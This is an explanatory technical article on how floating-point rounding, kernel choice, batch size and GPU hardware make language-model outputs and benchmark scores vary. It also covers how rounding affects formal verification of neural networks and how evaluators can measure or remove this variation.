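# Reliability of numerical computation in evaluating and formally verifying AI systems

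## How computers round numbers and why the order of additions matters

Neural networks, the simulators engineers test them in, and most of the programs that prove things about them calculate with floating-point numbers. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, like a number in scientific notation. Because the digits are limited, a computer rounds almost every result, and the rounding depends on the number format, the order of the operations, the software and the chip. Two machines that run the same network on the same input can therefore return slightly different numbers. These differences usually go unnoticed, but they matter when someone relies on one particular result, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the outcome of a simulated test, or a mathematical proof about how a network behaves.

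### Number formats and rounding

Each floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand and a power of two. *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives the example of −192, which is −1.5 × 2⁷. The paper is a white paper by NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most large networks run on. Many everyday numbers can't be written exactly in this form. Two thirds, for instance, is 0.101010… in binary and never ends, so the computer has to store a neighbouring number instead. By default, the IEEE 754 standard, which virtually all mainstream computers have followed since 1985, specifies the nearest one. If the exact result is halfway between two neighbours, it specifies the one whose last binary digit is 0.

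Most AI computation uses four number formats. The table lists their digits and ranges from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025). The other two columns are calculated from these.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff | Largest number | First whole number to which adding 1 has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2⁵³ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ |
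| FP32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 |
| FP16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 | 2¹¹ = 2,048 |
| BF16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁸ = 256 |

The unit roundoff is the largest relative error that one correctly rounded operation can make, and for a format with p significant binary digits it is 2⁻ᵖ. A single BF16 operation can be off by about 0.4%, a single FP64 operation by about one part in nine quadrillion. (The bound fails very close to zero, where computers fall back on "subnormal" numbers with fewer digits.)

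FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. BF16 has the range of FP32 but three fewer binary digits of precision than FP16. Both formats lose fine detail. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of 1.00012 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Both 16-bit formats round this number to exactly 1, while FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004.

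### One sum with two answers

Take the sum 256 + 1 + 1 in BF16. With eight significant binary digits, BF16 can represent only the even whole numbers between 256 and 512. The exact result of 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The last binary digit of 256 is 0, so the computer rounds to 256. Adding the other 1 leads to the same rounding again. If the two ones come first, nothing needs rounding at all:

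(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

Each rounding here follows the standard, and its error of 1 in 257 is just below the unit roundoff of 1 in 256. In FP32 both orders give 258, but higher precision only moves the problem to larger numbers. At 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, adding 1 twice in FP32 leaves the number unchanged, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218.

Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise, while FP32 gives identical bits both ways. Their other example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2, changes with the order even in FP32. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, includes a short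 program that shuffles eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in FP64. Ten thousand shuffles produced 102 different sums.

### Why the order changes from one run to another

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and every number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, often thousands of them. To use a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units, the routine that carries out the multiplication, called a kernel, splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel and then combines the partial sums. NVIDIA's white paper describes several ways to compute a sum of only four products. A program can add them one after another, add them in pairs, or merge each multiplication with the addition that follows. Each method gives the same answer on every machine that follows the standard, but two methods may give different answers.

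The way a kernel splits a sum depends on the size of the job. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software switches kernels as the batch grows. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference is so large because the example adds thousands of positive and negative products, with magnitudes up to a million, that largely cancel. Users cannot see how busy a server is, so the change looks random to them. Batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result regardless of how many others share the batch, avoid the problem but run more slowly.

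*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists the settings that must match for two runs of a language model to agree in every bit. In tests with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running such models, these were the GPU model, the software versions, the storage format of the network's parameters, the kernel variant, the batch size and the way the work was split over several GPUs. Results were identical on two physical cards of the same GPU model, and also when the other requests in a batch of the same size contained different text. Small changes, such as using a batch of five instead of four, sometimes made no difference, but a major update of the kernel libraries changed the network's internal values by 1% to 5%.

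The number of GPUs affects the result only if a sum is split across them. Operators can give each GPU a set of whole layers, so that it finishes its layers and passes the values to the next GPU. Cankaya spread a model over one, two and four GPUs in this way and found no change in the output. Operators can also give each GPU a slice of every matrix multiplication (tensor parallelism). The GPUs then have to combine partial sums, so changing the number of GPUs can change the order of addition.

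In all of these cases, a kernel run with the same settings adds in the same order each time. The exception is atomic addition, where arithmetic units add to a shared total as they finish, so the order depends on timing. According to Thinking Machines, running a language model normally involves no atomic additions. Cankaya found one case that does, an older kernel for networks compressed to small integers, whose results changed from run to run until a different kernel replaced it. Atomic additions are more of a problem elsewhere in scientific computing, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024) measured how replacing them affects performance in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*.

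### Fused multiply-add, compilers and libraries

Rounding can differ even when the order of additions stays the same. Most modern chips have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which computes x × y + z and rounds only once, at the end. Without it, the computer rounds the product and then rounds the sum. NVIDIA's white paper illustrates the difference by computing x² − 1 for x = 1.0008 in decimals with five significant digits. The exact square is 1.00160064, so the exact answer is 0.00160064. A fused operation gives 0.0016006. Separate steps round the square to 1.0016 and give 0.0016, an error 16 times as large.

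NVIDIA gives two FP32 inputs for which the fused operation returns the exact answer, 2⁻⁴⁶, while separate steps return 0. Both results conform to the standard. The result a user gets depends on the chip and on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and may fuse a multiplication with the addition that uses its result. Compilers also have settings for speed that can change results. In NVIDIA's fast mode, division and square root no longer give the nearest number, and subnormal numbers become zero.

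Apple's GPUs also replace subnormals with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that they found this difference when they built a language model whose training other people can repeat bit for bit. Results can also vary for functions such as sine, cosine and the exponential. Rounding their results correctly takes a lot of computation, so most mathematical libraries guarantee only that the error is small, and two libraries may return different last digits for the same input.

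### Matrix units

Chips differ most in their matrix units, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at very high speed. NVIDIA calls them tensor cores and AMD calls them matrix cores. They do not follow IEEE 754. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that rounding after every addition would require costly extra circuitry that AI work does not seem to need. The makers publish little about what the units do instead. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021) quotes NVIDIA's documentation: "The accumulation order, rounding and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified."

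Researchers have therefore had to work it out from outside. They feed in numbers for which two possible designs would give different answers, and infer the design from the output. Khattak and Mikaitis then wrote software models of the NVIDIA units and compared them with the real chips on millions of random inputs, correcting the models until no mismatch remained. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for three generations of AMD chips. For FP16 inputs and FP32 results they describe these designs, among others:

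| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept while adding | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | cut off |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | cut off |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | cut off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | to nearest |
| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | to nearest |

A unit of this kind aligns a group of products to the largest one, drops the digits that no longer fit at the right-hand end, and adds the rest in a single step. On a V100, adding two tiny terms to 2.25 can therefore give different results depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or 1 × 2.25. The circuit aligns the digits of these two products differently, and in the second case it drops the tiny terms.

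When tensor cores cut off digits, they do not quite round towards zero as IEEE 754 defines it, although Fasi, Higham and colleagues had concluded that they did. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, tested tensor cores with inputs that distinguish every pair of IEEE 754 rounding modes, and the hardware matched none of the modes. Rounding towards zero can never give a positive result above the true one, but tensor cores sometimes do, because a small negative term can be cut to zero before the addition.

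The choice also affects accuracy. When Khattak and colleagues used their models to build precise matrix products out of several FP16 or BF16 pieces, the B200 had a consistently larger error than the AMD chips, and the error grew with the length of the sums. They attribute this to NVIDIA truncating where AMD rounds to nearest. No software setting can make matrix units of different designs agree, so getting identical bits on different chips requires avoiding those units or emulating them in software. The ordinary arithmetic units are safer to use because their fused multiply-add follows IEEE 754 exactly.

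Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point out that a matrix product labelled FP32 often runs on the GPU's matrix units (tensor cores) in a format called TF32, unless the programmer switches this off. TF32 keeps only 11 significant binary digits of each input. Even true FP32 arithmetic can give different results on different GPUs, because NVIDIA's library uses different kernels on them. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix products in FP32 on an A100 and an L40S, and all seven gave different results on the two GPUs, though by less than one part in 200,000 of the size of the output.

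### Repeatable, identical and accurate

People often use "reproducible" to mean three different properties. A computation is repeatable if the same machine with the same settings returns the same bits every time, identical across machines if different hardware returns the same bits, and accurate if the result is close to what exact arithmetic would give. Donaghy and colleagues stress the difference between the first two, noting that the "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning software provides only repeatability.

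Suppose one machine starts at 256 and adds 1,024 ones in BF16, one at a time. It returns 256. Another machine first sums the ones pairwise, then adds the total to 256, and returns the correct answer, 1,280. The first machine returns the same result on every run, but that result is too small by a factor of five.

A program can be accurate without giving repeatable results or the same results on different machines. The 102 sums that Thinking Machines found by adding the same eight numbers in different orders all lie within 10⁻¹⁶ of the true value, zero. If timing determined the order, the result could vary between runs and between machines, but it would still be accurate enough for almost any purpose.

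If two machines are certain to give identical results on every run, each of them is also repeatable. But an evaluator often has only one run from each, and those can match by luck, even if both results are wrong and the next pair would differ. Cooper and colleagues saw a related coincidence, in which two GPU types gave identical bits for some matrix sizes because the library happened to use the same kernel on both. The library's specification doesn't guarantee this.

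Agreement between machines is poor evidence of accuracy. Every machine that follows the standard returns 256 for (256 + 1) + 1 in BF16, although the exact sum is 258. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Several questions on cuda (arithmetic, rounding, for loop ad performance)* compares the problem to owning two watches that show different times. The owner needs a better clock to tell which is right, which here means a calculation in higher precision.

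### Three kinds of claim that rounding can upset

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so one would expect the same text every time. But the decision margin, the gap between the scores of the best and second-best token, is sometimes tiny, so a small change in the scores can reverse their order. Yuan and colleagues show a case in BF16 where one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two texts differ from that word on, and one may end in a right answer and the other in a wrong one, which would change the benchmark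 score.

A simulator advances in small steps and computes each step from the one before, so a difference in the last digit of one step becomes part of the input to the next. Altair, which makes engineering software, warns in its manual page *Disable FMA in CUDA* that fused multiply-add can change simulation results slightly, and recommends switching it off when developers compare versions. Whether these slight changes die out or grow depends on what is being simulated, and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a car touches a pedestrian, can depend on a very small distance.

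Verifying a neural network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. A typical property is robustness, which means that every image within a certain distance of a given photograph receives the same label as the photograph. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier, and it is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Verifiers round their calculations too, and many guard against the resulting errors with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every step.

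That protects the proof about the network as a formula over exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this formula and the network as it runs on a given machine are different mathematical objects, and that a proof about one need not hold for the other. For example, if the last step of a network adds 256, 1 and 1, as in the sum at the beginning, the formula's output exceeds 256, but adding the numbers from left to right in BF16 gives exactly 256.

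## Measuring how far hardware and settings move a benchmark score

An evaluator can measure how much rounding affects a benchmark score by running the benchmark several times with the same model, prompts and decoding rule. The runs differ in GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size and number format, and cover every combination if the budget allows. Greedy decoding suits this test best because every run would return the same text in exact arithmetic, so any difference between two runs comes from rounding or a mistake in the set-up.

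For each run, the evaluator should record the accuracy, the length of every answer in tokens, and the position of the first token at which two answers to the same question differ. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls this position the first divergence step. It also reports an exact agreement rate, the share of prompts for which two configurations produce identical token sequences.

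Two machines can have the same accuracy on a benchmark while solving different questions. Du and colleagues changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16 on the same GPU, and between 49% and 100% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, 19% of the answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, switched between right and wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of its programs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same test outcome in both formats. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) applies the same kind of test to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. It compares H100 with A100 GPUs, batch sizes from 1 to 8, and three number formats.

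### Four models in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran the full procedure on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Two are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and two are ordinary chat models. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The team ran each model on two or four GPUs, either L40S or A100, with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32, and repeated these 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the chat models up to 2,048.

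The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations, in percentage points. This is roughly how far a typical run is from the average.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
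| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

(Yuan and colleagues print several of these zeros as numbers like 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is presumably rounding error in the calculation of the standard deviation.)

On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviations ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points in BF16 and never exceeded 0.8 in FP32. Those for FP16 usually fall in between, but not always (see the second row).

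The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the standard deviation of 9.15, so the gap between the best and worst runs is larger. On the A100s alone, the Qwen-based reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16. In FP32, it solved 13 in all six A100 configurations.

Answer lengths varied even more. When a reasoning model answered the same AIME problem in BF16, the standard deviation of its answer length averaged more than 9,000 tokens. For the two chat models, the averages were 211 and 119 tokens. In FP32, the average was zero for all four models.

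On MATH500 in BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model gave at least two different responses to 99.6% of the problems, and the responses diverged after about 65 tokens on average. In FP16, they diverged on 86% of the problems, after an average of 395 tokens. In FP32, they diverged after about 1,800 tokens, on 5.8% of the problems according to the paper's appendix but 2.2% according to its main text.

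Yuan and colleagues also tried to identify which setting matters most, but found no clear answer. On AIME'24 in BF16, the scores of the Qwen-based reasoning model had a standard deviation of 11.81 points on L40S GPUs and 5.44 on A100s. But the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens before its outputs diverged varied slightly more on the A100s. They consider the probabilities the better guide, because chance partly determines whether a shift in probability changes a score.

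### Why long answers suffer most

Suppose that two machines have a small probability p of choosing differently at each token. Their answers of L tokens are then identical with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. If p is one in a thousand, 200-token answers differ about 18% of the time, and 10,000-token answers almost always differ. Cooper and colleagues estimated p from measured decision margins and rounding differences. The formula typically gave about 1.5 times the divergence they observed, which is close for such a simple model.

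A change near the start of an answer can also affect more text when the answer is long. A chat model that writes "that" instead of "the" usually still reaches the same answer, but the same change may lead a reasoning model to try another method, make a mistake or reach its token limit before it finishes.

Yuan and colleagues report that close decisions are also common in reasoning models. BF16 can turn a close decision into a tie. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two scores in that range that differ by less can round to the same number. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on 100 GSM8K problems, using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The answers differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly equal BF16 scores at the step where the texts first differed.

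### What rounding does to the probabilities

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly instead of looking for changes in the text. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs (A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They batched each test question with 1 to 15 other randomly chosen questions, ran each case 50 times in BF16 on a single chip, and compared the runs up to the first token that differed.

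Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred where a token had a probability between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the difference arises in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% changes by about 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by about 0.1 percentage points.

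The four chips gave almost the same results, and so did four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding itself affects all models about equally, and that some models' benchmark scores vary more because those models write longer answers or more often choose between tokens with nearly equal probabilities. They suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run. This would save a lot of computation, but they have not tested the estimate against the actual spread of benchmark scores.

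Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found less. These results seem to conflict, but Yuan and colleagues fixed the batch size and changed the GPUs, while Fu and colleagues kept the GPU and changed the other questions in the batch. Those questions and their answers differ in length, so the kernels' workload probably changed from run to run even though the nominal batch size didn't.

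### Comparing 9.15 points with chance

A standard deviation of 9.15 points is less alarming than it sounds because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a model solved each problem independently with probability one half, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9.1 points. For N problems and an average score p, the general formula is √(p(1 − p)/N).

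The next table applies the formula to the Qwen-based reasoning model in BF16. The average scores come from the model's six A100 configurations, and the sizes of the LiveCodeBench parts are calculated from the percentages Yuan and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Problems | Average score | Measured standard deviation | Standard deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 45.6% | 9.15 | 9.1 |
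| MATH500 | 500 | 86.7% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 182 | 72.7% | 1.67 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 206 | 28.9% | 2.28 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 123 | 6.2% | 1.19 | 2.2 |

This suggests that running the model in another configuration has much the same effect as drawing a fresh set of answers, and that AIME'24 stands out mainly because it is so small. The figures are consistent with no configuration being better than another.

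The near-match on AIME'24 doesn't prove this. The formula assumes that every problem is equally uncertain, but real benchmarks contain some problems that a model nearly always solves and others that it never solves. If 10 of the 30 problems were certain successes, 10 certain failures and 10 coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points. Scores from fresh random samples should therefore vary less than the formula implies, as the scores in the other four rows do. The measured standard deviation of 9.15 is also imprecise, because twelve independent runs could produce it if the true value were anywhere between about 6.5 and 15.5. Settling the question would require the result of each problem in each configuration, together with repeated random samples from a single configuration.

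### Separating rounding from sampling and from the choice of questions

Many evaluators don't use greedy decoding. They let the software pick each token at random according to its probability, run the benchmark several times with different random seeds and report the average. The scores then vary even on one machine. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) splits the variance of a score S (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts, where C is the configuration:

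Var(S) = average over C of Var(S given C) + variance over C of the average score given C

The first part is sampling noise within a configuration, and the second is the difference between configurations. To estimate them, an evaluator runs every configuration R times on the same questions, with a different seed each time. The spread of the runs within a configuration gives the sampling noise. The averages of the configurations also differ from each other, but part of that difference is leftover sampling noise, which has to come off:

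configuration variance ≈ variance of the averages − (variance between seeds) / R

Evaluators often don't subtract sampling noise from the variation they see between configurations. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to AIME'24 in six configurations and averaged 16 runs in each. For the Qwen-based reasoning model, the six averages had a standard deviation of 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 runs, the figures were 0.37 and 0.74, so FP32 varied more. A single run's score has a sampling standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, so sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 9.1/√16 = 2.3 points with 16 runs and 9.1/√64 = 1.1 with 64. These results therefore give no evidence that the configuration shifts the average score.

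Rounding still affected the scores, because it can act like a new seed: once a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer is in effect a new random draw. In FP32, one of the chat models scored exactly 11.46% in all six configurations, as expected if the seeds were the same and no rounding difference was large enough to matter.

The same caution applies to the results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). They ran the same models on five computer clusters with different GPUs, and AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each score is an average over ten seeds, their stated default, sampling alone could put nearly 7 points between the highest and lowest of the five. They also report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The true standard deviation of a score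 based on 30 independently sampled answers can't exceed 9.1 points, so the largest reported figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations.

The choice of questions is another source of uncertainty, and repeating the benchmark doesn't reveal it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model's answers never change between runs, another hundred questions of the same kind could easily reverse their order, because each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5. Similarly, the FP32 score on AIME'24 was 43.3% in every A100 configuration, but as an estimate of how well the model does on competition problems in general, it has a standard error of about 9 points.

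When an evaluator compares two configurations, the variation from the choice of questions largely cancels, since both answer the same ones. The evaluator should then compare results question by question, counting the questions that only the first configuration solved and those that only the second did. Wang shows that when two models are compared by their overall scores on HumanEval's 164 problems, the gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

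An analysis of variance can understate how much answers change between repeats if it measures only differences between whole runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes 0.6% of the variation in its comparison of models to repeats, and 1.2% in its comparison of reasoning strategies. About a quarter of the variation is unexplained in both comparisons. Answers that switch between right and wrong independently of each other would mostly add to this unexplained variation, because they hardly change the average of a whole run.

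### A date that looked like a hardware effect

Tests of this kind can easily give different GPUs different prompts by mistake, as Cooper and colleagues discovered. Chat models receive each question inside a template, and the one for Llama-3.2 adds the current date. When a series of runs continued past midnight, some GPUs received prompts with one date and others received prompts with the next. Up to 37.6% of the prompts then gave different answers on different GPUs, when otherwise none would have. The same error made runs with different seeds seem to disagree, and it affected both the ordinary system and the one Cooper and colleagues had built to remove rounding differences.

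They fixed the date for all their reported results. The other models in their study have no date in their templates, so testing only those would not have exposed the problem. A more general safeguard is to save the exact sequence of input tokens for every question and check that it is identical in all configurations before comparing answers. Running one configuration twice, on different days, also helps. If the software is supposed to be repeatable and the two runs differ, something other than the GPU type has changed.

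### Larger models and models behind an API

Most of these measurements concern small models, and Yuan and colleagues say they did not extensively test models above 70 billion parameters. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) included the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They ran it with fixed seeds on two, four and eight GPUs, using three batch sizes. The nine configurations gave nine different answers to every AIME'24 problem, and an average of eight different answers to each of the 40 competition problems in AMC'23. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, changing only the number of GPUs moved AIME'24 accuracy by more than 4%.

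Size alone doesn't seem to make a model less sensitive to hardware and settings. Between configurations, the 32-billion-parameter model's token probabilities varied somewhat less than the 8-billion-parameter model's on AIME'24, but more on AMC'23. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a small rounding difference can send a token to entirely different experts. None of the four models they tested is a mixture of experts, so they didn't measure how much variation this adds.

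Many commercial models are available only through an API, so an evaluator can't choose the GPU or the batch size and often doesn't know them. The evaluator can still send the same questions repeatedly, at different hours and on different days, and compare the answers question by question. This measures the total variation that a user of the service experiences, but the evaluator can't separate the effects of rounding, hardware changes and unannounced model updates.

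Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes a cheap check based on them. The evaluator regularly sends the same short prompt, requests a single token and checks whether the log probabilities have changed. The method aims to detect changes in the model, the software or the hardware, so a change detected during an evaluation is a reason to repeat the affected questions, but it doesn't show that the provider has replaced the model.

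If the API returns only text, the evaluator has to compare samples of whole answers, which takes more queries. Repeating a full benchmark costs even more. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions a project that monitored five APIs in this way and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

### What to state with a score

Yuan and colleagues recommend publishing the average accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. For another evaluator to repeat a score, or to judge whether a difference from it means anything, the report also needs the settings that can change the result:

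- the exact version of the model, the format of its stored parameters and the format of the calculations, including whether TF32 was on
- the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the way the software split the network over them
- the versions of the inference program, the GPU libraries and the driver, and any setting that selects kernels
- the batch size, or the maximum number of simultaneous requests if the batch size varied
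- the full prompt after the template has filled it in, including any date
- the decoding rule, with temperature, other sampling settings, seeds and maximum answer length
- the number of questions, the number of runs and the result of every question in every run
- for an API, the provider, the model identifier and the dates and times of the requests

An error bar also needs a note on what varied between the runs. For the Qwen-based reasoning model, the result and its note could read: "We ran the 30 problems of AIME'24 once in each of six configurations (two or four A100s, with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32), using greedy decoding in BF16 with vLLM. The average score was 45.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points and a range of 36.7% to 53.3%. The standard deviation does not include variation from the choice of problems."

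## Removing the variation or averaging it out

An evaluator who knows how much a score varies between configurations can report an average over many runs, or change the computation so that the runs agree. The choice depends on the purpose. A developer checking whether a software update has changed a model's answers needs the old version to give the same answers every time, because otherwise any difference could come from rounding. Someone ranking two models needs a good estimate of each model's average score, and repeating an identical run doesn't improve that estimate.

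### Averaging over many runs

Yuan and colleagues advise evaluators to use random sampling and average over several runs if they have enough computing power, and to use FP32 if they can do only a single run with greedy decoding. Averaging needs no special software and also works for models available only through an API. It can take many runs, because the standard error of the average shrinks only with the square root of their number. A single run of AIME'24 has a sampling standard deviation of up to 9.1 points, so an evaluator may need 83 runs to bring the standard error down to one point. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 points, so five runs are enough.

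If all the runs use one configuration, any systematic effect of that configuration stays in the average. Spreading the runs over several GPU types and batch sizes also reduces this effect, and costs nothing extra if the evaluator already has the machines.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest that BF16 may need many more runs than FP32. On MATH500, they averaged four sampled runs per configuration, and the standard deviation of these averages across configurations was 0.32 to 0.60 points in BF16 and 0.03 to 0.33 in FP32, depending on the model. As on AIME'24, sampling noise alone could explain spreads of this size. FP32 probably looks better only because every configuration used the same seeds, which makes the averages agree with each other without bringing them closer to the model's true average.

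### Computing in FP32

Yuan and colleagues report that full FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. They developed an alternative, LayerCast, for the linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters and account for most of a language model's arithmetic. LayerCast stores these matrices in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before multiplying. The conversion is exact because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the problems got different answers in different configurations.

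LayerCast saves memory but not much time. A GPU generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and Cooper and colleagues point out that LayerCast writes an FP32 copy of each matrix to memory and then reads it back. The multiplication therefore fetches as many bytes as it would in full FP32. LayerCast also relies on NVIDIA's library, so its results still differ slightly between GPU types and batch sizes.

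### Batch-invariant kernels

In September 2025, Thinking Machines released batch-invariant kernels that still use BF16 but always add numbers in the same order. Only three operations in a language model compute long sums: normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size; matrix multiplication; and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens.

For normalisation, one GPU core adds up the whole list for a token, whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel would split each list among several cores when the batch is small, which is faster but changes the order of the additions. For matrix multiplication, the laboratory compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch size.

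Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and processing a long text is too slow unless several cores share the work. An ordinary kernel divides the text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the GPU busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The number of pieces depends on the batch. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

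The order must also stay the same when the server processes a text in several stages. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored tokens separately from new ones. Then 80 stored tokens take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, but the same 128 tokens processed together take four. Thinking Machines avoids this mismatch by storing the new tokens with the old ones before the attention kernel starts.

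To test the kernels, the laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The ordinary kernels produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

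Thinking Machines reports that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. A server running an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The laboratory had not put much effort into speed. vLLM and SGLang, another widely used inference program, have since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang builds on the laboratory's work.

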